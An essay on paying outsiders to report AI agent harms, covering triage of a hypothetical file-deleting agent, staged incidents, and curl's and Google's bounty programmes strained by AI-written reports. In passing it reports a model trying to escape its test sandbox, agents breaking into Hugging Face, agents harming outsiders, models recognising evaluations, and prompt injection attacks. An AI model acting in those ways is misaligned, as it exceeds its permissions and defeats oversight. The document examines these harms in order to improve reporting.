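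A company paying for such reports should test variations, for example by rewording the request, removing the source of pressure, or replacing an unusual file with an ordinary one. If the harm disappears after one small change, the researcher may have staged it, or may have found an unusual condition that users do encounter. The engineers would then need to find out how common that condition is. If the harm still occurs after several ordinary rewordings, it is much less likely that the researcher staged it.

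Palisade also judged entries partly on "viral potential", because it wanted examples that would draw public attention to AI risks. That criterion suited its purpose, but a company should leave it out, because a dull failure that recurs, such as deleting invoices every week, may matter more than a dramatic one that happens once.

### A hypothetical report about deleted photographs

Suppose a wedding photographer asks an agent to remove duplicate pictures from a folder. The agent deletes 4,000 originals and keeps the small preview copies. She sends the company a screenshot of the folder, which proves that the originals are missing but not how they disappeared. A triager would need the following:

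| Evidence | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation, saved instructions and project settings | Whether she had asked for the deletion, perhaps days earlier |
| Every file and message the agent read | Whether hidden instructions had hijacked it |
| Her permission settings and any approvals she gave | Whether the agent exceeded its limits or she had removed them |
| Each command, with its time and result | Whether the agent deleted the files, rather than the photographer or her backup software |
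| The product, model and tool versions | Which system to test |
| The original folder layout, with dummy pictures | How to recreate the starting state |
| The number of attempts, including harmless ones | Whether she had selected one bad run from hundreds |
| The state of her backups | How much she had lost |

The company could collect some of this automatically, and should compare her logs with its own in case she has edited them. If the agent ran on her computer, the company might have the model's commands but no record of what they did to the disk. Dummy pictures with the same names, sizes and layout should replace her clients' wedding photographs, so that she doesn't have to send the originals to strangers.

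Suppose the triager reruns the task 50 times and the agent deletes originals in four of them. That 8% rate would be far too low for a reward under the rule for hijacking, but it would be alarming here because an ordinary customer request can cause the harm without any attacker. Even before the engineers understood why the model had confused originals with previews, they could make the agent move files to a recycle bin and ask before deleting more than a hundred.

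### What users can add, and what they can't

The strongest reason to pay for such reports is that customers use agents in places a company would never think to test, with old software, badly named folders and years-old permissions. The faults may lie in how parts combine, as in the attack that Parameter Labs found on ChatGPT. Assembling the evidence takes work, but a reviewer can then count the missing files without specialist knowledge such as virology.

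The photographer also has little reason to do that work unpaid. Once she has recovered her pictures from a backup, she may simply cancel her subscription. Payment could persuade her to spend an afternoon collecting logs that help the next customer.

However, the companies already have many examples. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that the leading developers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, companies can conduct hundreds of thousands of model runs, so problems in even a small percentage of them add up to a very large number. A bounty could add more cases when staff already can't read all the ones they have.

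Those figures include tests designed to make models misbehave. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sealed environment in 1.5% of test runs where the task was impossible without leaving. Such tests are little help in estimating how often an agent would delete a customer's photographs. A company can reasonably refuse to pay for another example of behaviour it already knows well, but still pay for a user's report that exposes a missing protection in a product.

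Harmful behaviour that originates in training is a harder problem. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months before the break-in, and called it a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's account of the incident was 37 pages long, and a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, was 91. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked even these invited reviewers to examine only 7 to 13 July, long after the behaviour had emerged.

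A customer with a single transcript can't do what those researchers did, but she doesn't need to explain the model's training to show that an agent can empty a folder without asking. Under a separate clause, OpenAI considers other flaws case by case and asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of a missing confirmation box would meet that standard, but a report of a general tendency to pursue tasks too persistently might not.

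### The temptation to arrange an accident

A bounty for harmful accidents gives people a reason to cause them. A dishonest user could put worthless files on a spare laptop, claim they were valuable, and run the agent until it deleted them. The company might then pay him thousands of dollars even though he had lost nothing of value. It should therefore base the reward on the harm the fault could do to ordinary customers, and handle compensation claims separately.

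A worse risk is that bounty hunters could harm other people. AISI's agents had internet access and a difficult task, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led them to believe that they couldn't solve it within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks encourage misbehaviour, though some agents misbehaved even with proper instructions. A bounty hunter could deliberately set up similar conditions, leave the agent running, and then report any harm it did to a stranger's website. Requiring test accounts would protect other users' accounts, but not that website.

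The researcher would have put people who hadn't agreed to take part at risk, in the hope of being paid for the result, even though he never asked for an attack. In AISI's most serious case, the outcome depended on a human maintainer's caution, and no programme should rely on strangers being that careful.

Companies can remove much of this danger by providing a simulated workplace. Researchers could connect an agent to invented customers, a fake bank and a copy of a code-sharing site, all cut off from the internet, and give it ordinary work. If the agent deleted accounts or wrote to a customer without permission, the company would have a complete log and could reset the simulation. The rules could reward reports of unprompted harm in realistic tasks and exclude tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

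Simulations would not reliably measure how often agents do harm outside them. Turtayev and colleagues point to evidence that leading models can often recognise an evaluation. AISI couldn't determine how far its agents had treated real people as part of a fictional exercise. An agent might behave better in a simulation because it resembles a test, or worse because the people in it seem unreal. If a simulation reveals a missing permission check, the company should still repair it.

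For accidents in normal use, a small fixed payment for complete logs would be safer than a reward that rises with the damage. A company could offer, say, $300 when it needs a user's logs to investigate a new kind of failure. A photographer whose agent was deleting her pictures would get the same amount for losing four as for losing 4,000, so she would gain nothing by letting it continue. She should also keep any right to claim compensation and to tell other customers what happened.

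The company would have to keep its own records long enough to check. OpenAI found the Medicare breach almost two months after it happened, while *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a no-logging provision under which Google kept logs for only 72 hours. Longer storage makes investigations easier but leaves more private material to steal. A user could agree to let the company keep only the log of one incident.

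### Reports from people who have no account

Many useful reports don't need a reward. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing cases of misaligned behaviour and published six, including the lake example. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* explains that any OpenAI employee can ask for an investigation and public disclosure, although technical staff decide whether to publish. OpenAI could also accept such requests from customers and tell them what it finds.

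People outside the company who are harmed by one of its agents need a way to report it that doesn't require an account or a reproducible prompt. An open-source maintainer could send the suspicious code, the time it arrived and the identity that submitted it. The AI company could then search its records for a connection. Several companies might need to search, because the maintainer may not know which one made the model.

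Someone also needs to monitor the reporting address. OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Staff confirmed the vulnerability five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident four days after that.

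OpenAI had itself waited almost a month before sending the email. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. A reporting duty could cover the internal tests that outside researchers never see. It should also set a deadline, because the owner of a damaged system needs to hear about the breach before the company can fully explain it.

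## Machine-written reports and the cost of checking them

Somebody has to read every report a bounty attracts, and a chatbot can now write one in minutes. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026, and Google froze part of its bounty for open-source software that October, both because their reviewers couldn't keep up. These programmes paid for ordinary software flaws and didn't cover the behaviour of AI models, so only some of their experience applies to AI harms.

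### curl drops the money

curl had run its bounty on HackerOne since April 2019. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, but only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, as Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, complained. He classed about a fifth of the submissions as AI slop, meaning text that a chatbot had produced and nobody had properly checked. He suspected that AI had helped with many of the other bad reports too.

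Three or four of the seven members of curl's security team worked on each report, each spending between 30 minutes and three hours. That adds up to between 1.5 and 12 hours per report, or between 30 and 240 hours for each genuine flaw. The average reward was about $1,100, so at professional rates the checking would probably have cost more than the bounties. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

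Stenberg (2026) announced on 26 January, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, that curl would stop paying bounties at the end of the month. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project explained that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". curl has not replaced the payments with another reward, but it still accepts reports and credits the people who send them. It briefly took reports through GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March without a bounty (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

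The slop nearly disappeared that spring, but the workload grew. In April Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with AI. The team was confirming 15–16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that by late May curl was getting more than one report a day and he was spending nearly all his working time on them. The project then refused all vulnerability reports in July so its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly, which lets outsiders help assess them but gives attackers a little more time to exploit them.

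It is hard to tell how much ending the payments helped, because AI tools improved over the same months. Changing platforms probably didn't reduce the slop, since the slop did not come back when curl returned to HackerOne.

### Google's freeze

Google's Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program covers code Google publishes for anyone to use. In 2025 it offered $500 to $7,500 for a flaw in a flagship project. Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Google warned of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some of these reports described attacks that could not happen, and others identified real mistakes in code that never runs. Google demanded stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain lesser flaws. In the statement quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google only asked for better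 proof, although the article described this as a ban on AI-generated submissions.

The stricter rules soon proved insufficient. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, blaming a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (ITPro, *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions*). It still accepts reports about its software supply chain, such as a leaked password that would let an attacker publish a tampered version of its code. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 but has not committed to accepting product reports again. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) describes a wider complaint among technology companies that poorly researched AI reports make real flaws harder to find.

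Google did not publish a count of bad reports. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* mentions "thousands" without attributing the figure to Google.

Google's statement seems to contradict Stenberg's, since he considered the slop practically gone by then. One explanation is that Google was still paying for reports and curl wasn't. The two may also count invalid reports differently. About 85% of curl's reports in April did not describe a vulnerability either, and Stenberg puts the share that were "just a bug" at about 43% for most of 2026. If Google counts reports of ordinary bugs as invalid, it could have been receiving much the same mixture as curl.

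The platforms' figures call for some caution. Bugcrowd, whose clients include OpenAI, said that submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 and that most were false positives or low-quality AI findings, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd earns its money by running bounties, and companies have more reason to hire it if they receive more reports than they can sort themselves. Three weeks is also too short to establish a trend. Still, some other organisations acted as though the problem was real. Nextcloud, a software company, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports, and SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty had stopped accepting new submissions.

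### AI also finds real flaws

On 15 September curl received a report of a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team rated it High. Stenberg had written in May that curl's last High flaw dated from October 2023, when Satiro's overflow became public. Luna Tong at Anthropic found the new flaw using the company's OSS Scanner, which searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, so a project that ignored AI-assisted reports would have missed it.

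In November the same service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The scanner got the last one backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had to read every report to learn that 41 of the 45 identified something worth fixing, and that the scanner had greatly overstated how serious most of those were.

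TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, and attributes much of the increase to the new AI models. This is good evidence that AI can find many real flaws, but weaker evidence for paying outside researchers to look for them, because a company that runs the tools itself can choose how many findings to examine each week.

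OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, which shows that a company can still want more from outsiders despite the flood of machine-written reports. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google increased its top reward for Android to $1.5 million but cut payments for Chrome. It makes sense to pay more for severe flaws that existing tools miss and less for those that anyone can find with a model. But a large reward also attracts people who send in guesses, so a company that raises its rewards needs to be able to check reports cheaply.

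### The cost of one valid report

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 reports, 2% of which are valid, and an engineer spends 30 minutes checking each one. The engineer spends 500 hours to find 20 valid reports, or 25 hours per valid report. In general, the time per valid report is the time spent checking each report divided by the share that are valid.

The table keeps the 2% and varies the work. The times and hourly wages are also invented.

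| What the reviewer does | Time per report | Hourly wage | Hours per valid report | Cost per valid report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the result of an automatic replay | 2 minutes | $60 | 1.7 | $100 |
| Checks a claim about software by hand | 30 minutes | $60 | 25 | $1,500 |
| Pieces together an agent's logs | 2 hours | $60 | 100 | $6,000 |
| Reads biological instructions as a specialist | 3 hours | $150 | 150 | $22,500 |

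A large AI company could afford even the cost in the last row, since OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in biology. Finding people to check the reports would be harder. One virologist would need about a year and a half of full-time work to read a thousand such reports, and the company would probably rather have her improve the safeguards. If 20% of the reports were valid instead of 2%, she would spend 15 hours reading for each valid report she found.

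### What carries over to AI harms

AI companies face the same imbalance as curl, because one person with a good model can send a hundred reports in the time a reviewer needs to check one. They can also expect reports to exaggerate severity. Stenberg's team can usually settle such claims by asking whether anyone would ever use curl in the way the report describes, but reviewers of AI harms may disagree even when they have the same facts, as they did over Claude Fable 5.

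An AI company has one advantage over curl because it runs the service and may have logs. If OpenAI has kept the record, a program can check whether a reported conversation with ChatGPT took place. This would expose many fabrications before anyone read them. The records are less complete when an agent runs on the user's own computer.

Logs don't help with the near-duplicate jailbreaks that worried Google, and a model can now write thousands of them that all work. If researchers submitted these, the share of valid reports would be very high, but the company would learn almost nothing new.

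curl's success in getting good reports without paying is also a poor guide. Credit for finding a flaw in software with some thirty billion installed copies is valuable publicity, and several of curl's better reports have come from companies that develop AI tools for finding bugs. A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement can't advertise it. A customer whose agent deletes her files usually has no product to promote.

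### Filters and the honest reporters they keep out

Any filter will reject some real reports. Suppose the company in the first example adds a five-minute screening that removes 90% of the invalid reports but also 10% of the valid ones. Screening takes 83 hours, and the engineer then spends 58 hours on the 116 remaining reports, 18 of which are valid. Each valid report therefore takes under eight hours instead of 25. The company has saved most of its reviewing time but missed two real flaws. That may be worthwhile if the two flaws are ways to make a chatbot swear, but not if one of them lets strangers read private chats.

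Requiring a proof of concept shifts more of the work to the reporter. Stenberg asks for a script that triggers the flaw, because otherwise his team has to write one. AI tools can now produce such scripts from a prompt or two, so a script no longer shows that the reporter put in much effort, but one that doesn't work still exposes a false claim. The requirement excludes people who saw a problem once and can't reproduce it. It would have excluded Uzonyi when ChatGPT showed him what looked like a stranger's medical records.

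Automatic reproduction saves the most time. Google's *From finding to fixing* claims a "near-zero false positive rate" for OSS-Fuzz, the company's service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs until something breaks. An AI company could build something similar for prompt injection by replaying each attack many times against dummy accounts and passing on only those that move a planted file. This would screen out researchers' valid reports if the attacks needed something the test system lacked. Parameter Labs' attack on ChatGPT, for instance, relied on a YouTube service and a signed-in user's browser. The system would also miss attacks that harm people only through words, such as the false medical result in the attack on Gemini.

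Both biological bounties admit researchers by application, which limits the number of reporters before any reports arrive. This suits a search that requires expertise and produces dangerous text, but it keeps out self-taught researchers with no affiliation or track record, as well as ordinary users who find a problem by accident.

Reputation scores seem fairer because they depend on past work. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project rejects a report as not applicable, but Stenberg found that this hardly deters newcomers, who can open another account the next week. He has also asked for limits based on account age. But most of curl's reports come from people who are new to the project, so a programme that accepted only established reporters would turn away most of its honest reporters along with the bad ones.

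Submission fees could work better against guesswork. Suppose a sender has a 2% chance of winning $500, and the company charges a $20 fee that it refunds for valid reports. Each guess loses the sender $9.60 on average, while a careful researcher with a 60% chance still gains $292 on average. But a one in a thousand chance of $30,000 is worth $30, so the same fee would not deter people aiming for the top rewards. A fee is also hardest on students and researchers in poorer countries, and on anyone whose genuine finding turns out to be a duplicate. Stenberg thought a fee "rather hostile" for an open project. A further problem in a company's programme is that the company would keep the money whenever it rejected a report.

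A cap on the number of open reports per person protects reviewers from sudden floods, although a determined spammer can use several accounts. The cap mainly inconveniences prolific researchers. In 2025 Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of over two hundred possible problems, which he had found largely with an AI tool, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result. With a cap of five, he would have had to send them in batches over many weeks. Stenberg advises people with a long list to ask the project how it wants to receive it. A company could make an exception to the cap and accept such lists from people whose first few reports prove sound.

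Quality bonuses don't exclude anyone, but they favour programmers and fluent writers over customers who have seen real harm. They also do little to stop slop, since the sender of a bad report loses nothing by missing a bonus. But bonuses can make good reports quicker to check if they reward the right things. Stenberg wants reports to open with a short paragraph written by a person, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, mentions a 736-line report. He also welcomes a suggested repair, but a company should be wary of paying extra for one without testing it. TechRadar reports that when researchers at 1Password tested AI-written patches, about half left at least one way to exploit the flaw.
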